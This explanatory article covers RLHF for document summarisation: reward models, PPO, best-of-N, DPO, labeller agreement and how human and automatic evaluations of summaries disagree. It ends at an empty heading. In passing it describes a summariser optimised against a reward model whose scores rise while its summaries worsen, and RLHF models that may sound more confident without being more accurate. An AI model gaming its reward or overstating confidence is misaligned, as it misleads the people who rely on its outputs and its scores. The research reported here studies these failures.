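# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for document summarisation: how quality is measured and how it goes wrong

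## How a summariser is trained on human preferences

Automatic summarisation turns a long text into a short one that keeps what matters. Large language models do this by writing new sentences, and nobody has a formula for how good those sentences are. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements instead. People compare pairs of summaries, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and the summariser is then trained to write summaries that the second model scores highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that set the pattern, trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit and found that people preferred the results to the summaries the posters had written themselves. Its data has since become one of the most popular test beds for RLHF methods.

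### The task and the data

Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys a post to someone who reads only the summary. It had to be shorter than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many different summaries can meet these requirements, and people disagree about which is best. In one post, a bride-to-be dreads shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. One model summary described her as doubting whether to try on dresses and doubting her bridal party. It conveys the general situation, but the first doubt isn't in the post. Another mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four labellers (the people paid to compare summaries) chose the first and three chose the second.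 The researchers picked this post from ten on which labellers had disagreed because it most sharply showed the conflict between coverage and precision, which anyone summarising under a word limit faces to some degree.

Most studies use one or both of two datasets. Reddit TL;DR is named after the line or two that people often add to their long posts under the heading "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *TL;DR*, mined these summaries from a large crawl of Reddit, and Syed, Völske and colleagues (2017), in *Webis-TLDR-17*, put the collection at about 4 million pairs from 2006 to 2016. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, and posts whose summaries fell outside a range of 24 to 48 tokens. They chose this range to keep length from swaying judgements of quality,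 but length still swayed them. The filtering left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The poster's own TL;DR serves as the reference summary, the human-written text that a dataset supplies for each document. These references vary in kind as well as quality because Reddit users write TL;DRs for different purposes. The dataset's card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, lists requests for help and personal verdicts alongside true summaries.

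The other dataset, CNN/DailyMail, pairs news articles with the "highlights" that ran beside them on the news sites. The Daily Mail part alone holds 220,000 articles averaging 653 words, with summaries averaging 55, according to *TLDR* (2020), a paper on summarising scientific articles. Stiennon and colleagues used the dataset only to test whether a model trained on Reddit could also summarise news. They did not train on it mainly because text copied from the articles scores too well as a summary. Labellers gave the first three sentences of an article a mean quality of 6.23 out of 7, against 5.54 for the reference summaries. The copied sentences were 50% longer, but still scored 5.68 after a regression adjusted for length. The researchers also examined the 20 cases (of 143) in which a reference had lost badly. Thirteen of these references omitted a key point, probably because highlights assume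 a reader who has seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitates such references well will learn to omit key points and add unsupported information.

Reference summaries matter because the traditional automatic score depends on them. *ROUGE* (2004) defines measures that count the words, word sequences and word pairs a summary shares with human-written ones. If the reference is "the dog bit the postman" and a system writes "the postman bit the dog", all five words and three of the four two-word sequences match, even though the meaning is reversed. A good summary can also get a low mark because it uses different content or words from the reference, and *TLDR* gives this as the reason for collecting several reference summaries for the papers in its test set.

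### From imitation to a reward model

In the first step, Stiennon and colleagues took language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), already trained on general text, and fine-tuned them to imitate reference summaries, predicting each one token by token. These fine-tuned models are the supervised baselines. Their training objective is weak because the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it rewards the models for copying bad references along with good ones.

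Next come the comparisons. Labellers read a post with two summaries and chose the better one, under a protocol with a good deal of training and checking behind it. The researchers gathered 64,832 such judgements in batches, retraining their models between batches and sending new samples out for comparison. In about 28,000 of the pairs one side was a reference summary; the rest set model outputs against each other, most of them from supervised models and a smaller number from models that had already trained on feedback. (The released files hold more than the paper's count. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of the study, trained on 92,858 pairs.)

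The reward model turns these choices into a score. It starts as a copy of the supervised baseline with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a post and a summary. Training minimises the pairwise loss

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_w$ is the summary the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model, whose parameters are $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability, and the logarithm is natural.

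Suppose the summary the labeller preferred scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person would make the same choice. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other summary, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training would then have adjusted the scores much more strongly, pushing them towards each other.

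The reward model is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, in which the probability of choosing one summary over another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. Adding 10 to the score of every summary of a post therefore changes no prediction, so the absolute level of a score is meaningless without a chosen zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the reference summaries average 0. On that scale, a summary scoring 1.5 should beat a reference that scores exactly 0 about 82% of the time, if the reward model is right.

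### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the last step the summariser, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the supervised baseline, writes summaries, receives scores, and shifts its probabilities towards what scored well. This stage needs posts but no reference summaries, so the researchers could draw on a larger pool of 287,790 posts. The reward for a summary is

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

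where $\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, writes summary $y$ for post $x$, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the supervised baseline (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the baseline's.

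If a summary has a reward-model score of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 14, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.7 and the reward after the penalty is 0.8. These values are realistic, since the final 6.7B policy was trained with a $\beta$ of 0.05 and ended at a KL divergence of 14. A log-ratio of 14 means that the policy is about 1.2 million times as likely as the baseline to write that exact summary. For a 40-token summary, this is an average factor of about 1.4 per token.

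The penalty keeps the policy from producing only one type of summary. It also keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are unreliable on other kinds of text. If the penalty is too weak, the scores keep rising while the summaries get worse.

The algorithm that does the updating is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for robot control and video games, to fix a practical problem: if a learner takes several training steps on one batch of experience, it often changes so much that its performance collapses. PPO maximises

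$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

For a summariser, $t$ runs over the tokens. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The advantage, $A_t$, estimates how much better the outcome was after that token than expected, and $\epsilon$ sets the width of the permitted band. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and led to a better summary than expected, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the value Huang and colleagues used. The objective then improves as the probability rises to 0.12 and gains nothing beyond that. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains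 that clipping approximates an explicit limit on the size of each update without the heavier computation that earlier methods needed.

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits the change in a single update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the supervised baseline, regardless of the number of updates.

The reward model scores only finished summaries, so the expected reward comes from another network, the value function, which learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished summary. Stiennon and colleagues gave it separate parameters from the policy and initialised it from the reward model. They ran PPO for a million summaries, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7B model. Some summaries reach the length limit without an end marker. Huang and colleagues gave these a fixed score of −1, and suspect that the original code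 did the same.

### Best-of-N and DPO

A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the supervised baseline writes N summaries of the same post, and the one the reward model scores highest is the output, with no further training. The KL divergence from the baseline depends only on N and equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and only 5.2 for N = 512. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries with the same average reward to be about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the baseline to reach that reward. The drawback of best-of-N is the extra computation at run time, since with N = 64 the system writes 64 summaries to deliver one. Researchers mostly use the method to study reward models, because it shows how optimising a score changes summaries without the quirks of PPO.

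Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each summary its baseline probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi^{\text{SFT}})$ plus a term that depends only on the post. The pairwise loss uses differences between two summaries of one post, so that awkward extra term cancels and what remains is

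$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with $\pi_\phi$ the policy in training. If the log-ratio is +6 for the preferred summary and −10 for the other, a $\beta$ of 0.05 gives implicit scores of 0.3 and −0.5. The gap is again 0.8 and the predicted preference again 0.69. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training. On Reddit TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO summaries beat the references about 61% of the time and PPO summaries 57%, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. The implicit scores may be a worse guide to human choices than a separate reward model, however: Huang and colleagues found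 them less accurate on held-out comparisons at all three model sizes they tried.

### The headline result and the three stand-ins for quality

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one system's summary is preferred to another's. In the main experiment of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries. The 1.3B model trained on feedback had a win rate of 61%, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

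A perfect imitator of the references would win about half its comparisons, so 43% is not far below the most that imitation can be expected to reach, and a much smaller model trained on feedback exceeded that limit. However, the references were Reddit users' own TL;DRs, some of which are hardly summaries, and part of the margin comes from the feedback models' longer summaries. More was also spent on the feedback data. Collecting the training judgements took thousands of labeller hours, and the researchers could not afford to spend as many again on having people write good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that feedback beat imitation of these particular references, but not whether it would have beaten imitation of better ones produced for the same money. Huang and colleagues reproduced the basic finding independently by rebuilding the pipeline on open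 models. Their best 6.9B model reached a win rate of nearly 80%, but the judge was GPT-3.5, so that figure is not comparable with the 61%.

That change of judge matters because the process never measures quality directly. It relies on three substitutes, and each can be wrong while the other two are fine. The first is the labellers' judgement, which replaces the researchers' own. The researchers had defined a good summary as one they themselves judged good, but they could not make tens of thousands of comparisons, so they hired labellers. In an earlier project by several members of the same team, the labellers had been happy with summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor.

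The reward model stands in for the labellers, but it can misjudge texts that any person would find easy to compare. Given a post's title and the same title written twice, the 6.7B reward model scored the single title higher in only 58% of cases.

In the main experiment, the labellers also did the final evaluation, so any preference they had for the wrong qualities would have entered the training data and then raised the win rate too. Later studies often use a language model as the evaluator, and the wording of its prompt can change which method wins. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, people preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when asked to choose the better and more concise summary, and 47% when asked only for the better one.

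## What people say when they judge summaries

People judge summaries by choosing the better of two, rating one on qualities such as accuracy, or checking which facts from a reference summary it contains. These methods can rank the same systems differently, so a claim that people prefer one system's summaries means little unless we know what the judges saw and what they were asked.

### Choosing the better of two

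Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few people to do the same, discussed the disagreements and wrote instructions for a larger group. New recruits came from a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, and went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these comparisons, they learned straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. They were paid by the hour, so they didn't earn more by rushing.

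In each comparison, the labeller first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. These notes, called naive interpretations, reveal ambiguities that someone who already knows the story would resolve without noticing. The labeller then compared the summaries with the post in view and rated them on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The reward model's loss uses only which summary the labeller preferred. The researchers used the confidence ratings to choose between reward models. For each labeller, they estimated the confidence level above which the labeller's answers should match the researchers' own 80% of the time, and they used only the answers above that level.

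The labellers' instructions described a good summary as a shorter text that has the essence of the original, and listed six qualities roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. There were no fixed rules for trading one quality against another, so labellers had to learn this from practice and feedback. The reward model therefore learned to weigh accuracy against the other qualities in a way that nobody had written down.

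Even ordinary comparisons are hard to judge. In one that the researchers drew at random, a vet's assistant complains about fleas that survive every treatment except the drug Comfortis, and worries about its side effects. One summary lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to, and according to the other, nothing has worked. Both contradict the post, so a labeller has to decide which error matters less.

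### How often labellers agree

On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised baseline, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance, and labellers matched the researchers' judgements about as often as the researchers matched each other's. When the researchers discussed cases, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have brought out details that one of them had missed, or it may simply have led them to settle on one answer.

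Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Pooling helps: on comparisons with enough shared labels, a single labeller matched the researchers 72% of the time and the most common answer among three labellers matched them 77% of the time. A simple calculation shows that this is roughly what one would expect if the disagreement came from individual slips. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each person finds it independently with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability

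$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which equals 0.72 when $p$ is 0.83. The majority of three such people is right 92% of the time and agrees with a fourth person 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. Some pairs have no right answer in this sense, though, and for those extra votes only measure the split more precisely. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison anyway, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

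Agreement also depends on what people compare. Two labellers agreed on 71% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised baseline but on only 60% of pairs from the 6.7B policy after training on feedback. The 60% figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop is plausible because summaries are harder to choose between when they are more uniformly good. Agreement among the researchers also fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs, which came from a single trained policy. Comparison labels are therefore likely to get noisier as a model improves.

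Low-confidence labels improved the reward model's accuracy less than high-confidence labels did, but removing them made it less accurate. Excluding labellers with poorer agreement did not help either.

These rates measure how well the labellers applied the researchers' own standard. Of the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and more than four in five had a university degree. Other readers might weigh completeness against accuracy differently, and the rates can't show whether they would, because the researchers selected and trained the labellers for agreement.

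### Rating each quality separately

A choice between two summaries does not show why the labeller made it, so for part of their evaluation Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A 7 for coverage means the summary has all the important information a reader needs to understand the situation, and a 4 means it is missing at least one important piece. Even a small statement that is not in the post limits the accuracy score to 5, and a substantial one lowers it to 4. Coherence is how easy the summary is to understand on its own, and labellers were instructed to treat this as more important than grammar.

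Labellers split four to three between an inaccurate summary of the wedding-dress post and an incomplete one. With one label per comparison, that pair would enter the training data as a plain win for one summary. Separate ratings for accuracy and coverage record both faults. Under the rubrics, the first summary can score at most 5 for accuracy because it includes a doubt the bride never expressed, and the second can score at most 4 for coverage because it leaves out the story.

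The models trained on feedback scored higher than the supervised baselines on all four scales, most clearly on coverage. Labellers gave the top overall mark to 45% of the 6.7B policy's summaries, against 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the references. Across models, the overall score closely followed coverage, while coherence was high for every model and varied little between them. When labellers preferred one system on short Reddit posts, it was largely because its summaries included more, which is one reason length complicates the results.

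Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what a single overall score leaves out. They pooled results from three tasks, only one of which was summarisation (of news articles). One group of crowd workers gave each of 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten types of error each text contained, including factual errors and inconsistency with the source. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on such scores would penalise a false statement only lightly.

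Asking people to mark errors directly does not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the instructions asked workers to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms. Workers still reported more factual errors in these texts, apparently because a bad first impression affected how they judged the facts.

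A second experiment found a similar effect for tone. Hidden instructions made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, especially in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowd workers reported more. The researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, which doesn't show whether confidence raised the scores or better texts sounded more confident.

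If people overlook errors in confident prose, training on their preferences may make models more confident without making them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2 13B, a Meta chat model trained with RLHF, which sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways, and the experiment did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without human feedback.

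### Counting content units

A narrower question leaves less room for general impressions. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, split reference summaries into atomic content units, each stating one fact with just enough context to make sense. If a reference reads "The council closed the old bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks", the units might be that the council closed the bridge, that the bridge is old, that the closure was on Monday and that engineers found cracks. The researchers wrote all the units themselves. Crowd workers then decided, unit by unit, whether a system's summary contained the fact. The score is

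$$f(s,\mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of units from the reference and $\mathcal{A}_s$ is the subset that appears in summary $s$. A summary with three of the four facts about the bridge scores 0.75.

Longer summaries have more room for matching facts, so a second version of the score includes a penalty:

$$\tilde f_\alpha(s,\mathcal{A},r) = e^{\min\left(0,\ \frac{1-|s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)} f(s,\mathcal{A})$$

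Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is 2, the summary has 80 words and the reference has 50, the penalty multiplies the summary's score by $e^{-0.3}$, or about 0.74, which reduces a score of 0.75 to 0.56. The penalty applies only to summaries longer than the reference. The researchers chose $\alpha$ so that scores would no longer correlate with length.

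Crowd workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.75, against 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections of summary ratings. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The resulting benchmark has about 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems and three datasets. *PreSumm* (2025), which tries to predict how well systems will summarise a document before any of them has done so, uses these scores as its gold standard.

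Because the collection was large, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues could also work out how many documents a human evaluation needs. Recent evaluations typically used 50 to 100. When two systems differ by one or two points of ROUGE recall, a test on 100 documents detects the difference only about 20% of the time, and a test on 500 about half the time. With the usual sample sizes, the chance of detecting a difference reaches the conventional target of 80% only when the systems are more than five points apart. A small study that finds no difference between two good summarisers is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

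Agreement is high partly because judges check only how much of the reference's content a summary covers. A summary gets no credit for an important fact that the reference omits, and the basic score doesn't penalise false statements, so other methods are needed to measure accuracy.

Annotators in the study judged the same systems under several protocols. Their judgements against the article alone barely correlated with their judgements against the reference. The article-based judgements did correlate strongly with general preferences that the annotators held regardless of the article. These preferences favoured longer summaries and did not favour the references. General-purpose models such as GPT-3 beat smaller, specially trained summarisers when people judged without a reference, and lost to them when people judged with one. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues conclude that a model trained on human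 feedback may learn these general preferences and then win open-ended evaluations without conveying the article any better. It is also possible that the reference-based protocol favoured the smaller models, because they had learned to imitate the kind of reference it used.

### When the reference is the weak side

Whether a summary is judged by beating a reference or by matching it, the result depends on how good the reference is. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated the CNN/DailyMail references below the first three sentences of the articles. Most of the gap came from 20 references that lost by three points or more. Without them, the references' relative score would have been about half a point higher. Only seven references won by a similar margin.

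A model can therefore outscore these references without summarising especially well. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that Google trained on the same dataset, copied heavily from the articles and averaged 5.92, against 5.54 for the references. The Reddit references are harder to beat by copying, because labellers gave low scores to simple extracts from the posts. They are still a modest standard, as fewer than a quarter earned the top mark.

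A bad reference summary is easy for a model to beat in a head-to-head comparison, but it lowers a good summary's score in unit counting. A faithful summary gets no credit for including a key point that is missing from the reference, and it loses credit for omitting an invented fact that the reference contains.

### Whether models have caught up with people

By 2024 several studies had found that language models summarised as well as people or better. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred model outputs to the references in their datasets. In *Summarization is (almost) dead* (2023), Pu, Gao and Wan found that people preferred model summaries to human-written ones, and they drew the strongest conclusion, that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) commissioned new summaries of news articles from professional freelancers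 and found the models' summaries roughly comparable.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, cite these results and reach the opposite conclusion. They compared human references with summaries by five leading models of spring 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5), none of which had special training for the task. Their five datasets go well beyond the usual news stories, and they evaluated every system with human raters, model judges, automatic fact-checking and statistics of the language.

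For the human track, experts with doctorates in relevant fields first rated 20 samples from each dataset. Crowd workers rated the same samples and qualified only if their ratings correlated well enough with the experts'; 167 of 787 candidates qualified. Three qualified workers rated the summaries of each of 1,820 sources. Each rater saw the source and six anonymous summaries in random order, and did not know that a person had written one of them. The rater scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality.

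Raters ranked the human reference above the model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset. The references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the references on coherence. On conciseness, only one of the five models differed significantly from the references. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.70 on every scale and dataset. It was this high partly because the researchers sent raters reminders when agreement fell and excluded those whose scores drifted away from the others'.

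Since the models may have seen the published references during training, the researchers also paid crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset, from the same instructions the models had received. With these summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset, though only by 0.03 to 0.09 points. The researchers infer that contamination had hidden part of the gap. It seems at least as likely that the lead grew because the new writers, unlike the original ones, were following the instructions that defined the task.

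In the second track, the five models judged the summaries on the same scales, excluding each model's judgments of its own summaries. The references won 70% to 95% of these comparisons. Including self-assessments shrank the references' lead in informativeness and faithfulness against every model but never eliminated it. On coherence and conciseness, where the margins were small, three leads reversed. The model judges agreed with the human majority on roughly 72% to 84% of pairs, so they support the human judges' result here. But the models may share biases from similar training, which excluding self-assessments does not remove.

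In the third track, the researchers split each summary into separate claims and checked them with four automatic methods. By default, the methods could use either the source or the web as evidence for a claim. The references scored an average of 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then repeated the check using only the source as evidence, because most earlier work had done so. The table gives the results by dataset. Each gap is the reference's score minus the average score of the five models. The informativeness and faithfulness gaps come from human ratings on the five-point scale for 24 sources per dataset, and the last column averages the four automatic methods.

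| Dataset | What the summaries condense | Informativeness gap | Faithfulness gap | Supported claims, source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | +0.40 | +0.34 | +0.063 |
| SciNews | Research papers, for lay readers | +0.34 | +0.37 | −0.052 |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles on one event | +0.38 | +0.32 | +0.065 |
| VISTA | Recorded conference talks | +0.35 | +0.29 | +0.064 |
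| EurLexSum | EU legislation in 24 languages | +0.45 | +0.38 | +0.063 |

The result changes direction only on SciNews. Its references are news articles about research, and their writers add background that is true but not in the paper. A check against the source alone counts this background as unsupported. The human score on SciNews recovered to about the level of the other datasets when web evidence was allowed. Whether such additions are a fault depends on the purpose of the summary. They help a lay reader, but someone who wants to know what the paper claims can't tell which statements come from it.

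The fourth track compared the language of the summaries. The references had a more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, while the models kept closer to the order of the source. The references were also shorter relative to their sources, so neither extra length nor the 1,024-token limit on the models' output is likely to explain why the references were judged more informative.

The researchers also asked the five models to write an abstract for the researchers' own unpublished paper, and found eight errors across the five results. Claude's abstract gave the number of linguistic metrics as eight instead of seven and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. GPT's named the wrong model as the closest to the human references. This is only an illustration, since the researchers marked the errors themselves and the human-written abstract used for comparison was their own.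 Still, it shows how easily readers who don't know the source well can miss a mistake in a fluent summary.

### Why the studies disagree

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to protocol. They argue that smooth prose can make up for missing content when people give only an overall preference. The findings on general preferences in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* support this. Their own results fit this argument less well, because their raters also preferred the references overall. However, those raters had just scored each summary for informativeness and faithfulness, which may have drawn their attention to content before they ranked the summaries. An experiment in which half the raters gave only the ranking would test this.

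They also blame checking facts only against the source, which penalises writers who add true background. This explanation is limited, because the table shows that the references did better on four of the five datasets even under that rule, including the news dataset.

The quality of the references probably matters more. A study that uses scraped highlights as its human standard compares the models with weak summaries. But weak references cannot explain the rough parity between model and human summaries that Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found, because freelancers wrote new summaries for that study.

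The sources also differ, as many of the earlier results concern single news articles, which are short and often put the main points first. When model judges scored the SciNews summaries, the human-written ones led in informativeness by 0.18 points on the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 on the longest third. Their lead in faithfulness rose from 0.26 to 0.57. A model may well match a person on a short news story but fall behind on a long paper. The 2026 study differs from the earlier ones in its references, protocol and sources at once, so it cannot show how much each contributes to the difference in results.

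Its result also depends on the models and prompts used. Better prompting narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a test on 120 sources, references beat the average model on informativeness 75% of the time when the prompt was a single sentence, 71% with the detailed default prompt, and 66% when the models first had to list the main claims and the evidence for them. The researchers collected these summaries between March and May 2026, so the comparison does not cover the stronger models released since then.

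### Sources too long to check

Stiennon and colleagues thought inaccurate summaries of news articles were easy to notice because one only has to read the article. That assumption fails for long sources. According to the instructions for CNNSum, a novel may run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters. Reading 100,000 characters at 500 a minute takes 200 minutes, but the crowd workers who wrote the new summaries had at most 120 minutes for each source. Either the novels in that sample were much shorter or some writers did not read all of theirs.

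The raters had the same problem, because judging informativeness requires knowing what the source contains. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues don't report how long the raters spent reading. Their raters agreed more closely on the informativeness of the novel summaries (0.84) than on any other quality in any dataset. This may be because novels have plots that make omissions obvious, or because the raters skimmed and all relied on the same visible cue, such as the number of events a summary mentions. An agreement statistic can't distinguish between these explanations.

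Errors that labellers miss limit RLHF training as well as evaluation, because the reward model cannot learn from them. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they most wanted to extend human feedback to tasks whose outputs people cannot easily evaluate. One approach they mention is to train models that help people evaluate quickly and accurately. The labeller's judgement would then depend partly on how accurate the helping model is.

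## How well automatic scores and reward models agree with people

In the PPO runs of Stiennon and colleagues, each policy generated a million summaries, too many for people to judge, so an automatic score had to replace the labellers. In an agreement study, researchers take pairs of summaries that people have already compared, score both, and count how often the summary the person chose scores higher. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Even a perfect score would fall short of 100%, because people make mistakes and disagree with one another.

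### Why both summaries come from the same model

Measured agreement between a score and people depends on which pairs of summaries the study includes. Suppose every pair sets a strong model's summary against a weak model's, and the strong model also writes longer summaries. People will mostly choose the strong model's summary, so a rule that always picks the longer text will agree with them most of the time. The same rule might be useless for choosing between two summaries by the strong model, which is the kind of choice scores are used to make in best-of-N and, in effect, in reinforcement learning.

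Stiennon and colleagues took both summaries in each pair from the same policy at the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Neither summary then comes from a better model, and a score can't agree with people just by telling two models' styles apart.

*SQuALITY* (2022) introduced a dataset for summarising long documents and compared automatic metrics with human ratings of quality. Every metric had a substantial positive correlation with the ratings when human-written and model-written summaries were pooled. The correlations were weak within either group alone, so the pooled result mostly reflected the gap between the groups.

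### The agreement rates

The table shows the percentage of the time that each score's choice matched a labeller's. Log probability here is the logarithm of the probability that the 6.7B supervised baseline assigns to the summary. The last two rows are simple rules for comparison. The standard errors are at most 2.2 points for the scores and rules, and 1.7 to 5.9 points for the labellers.

| Compared with a labeller's choice | Reddit, 1.3B supervised baseline | Reddit, 6.7B supervised baseline | Reddit, 6.7B policy trained on feedback | News, 6.7B model trained on news |
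|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 66.9 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8 | 67.5 | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| Log probability | 61.9 | 54.3 | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| Pick the longer summary | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 62.4 |
| Pick the one that copies more | 58.0 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 49.6 |

The larger reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did, even on news, which it had never trained on. On pairs from the 1.3B baseline, it agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, the same rate as the labellers. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% for the smaller reward model on news, but this is the table's figure for length, so it looks like a slip.) Across seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the number of comparisons added only about 1.1 points of accuracy,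 and doubling the model's size added about 1.8.

ROUGE agreed with people much less often. It did no better than always picking the longer summary on pairs from the 6.7B baseline, and no better than chance on pairs from the policy trained on feedback. On Reddit, the policies trained on feedback also had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised baselines, although people clearly preferred the policies' summaries.

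Log probability, which is close to what supervised training maximises, agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the weakest model's summaries but slightly less than half the time on the strongest model's. The poor agreement is partly because every extra token lowers a text's total probability. On Reddit, the shorter summary had the higher log probability in 70% to 74% of pairs.

### How much of the drop is noise

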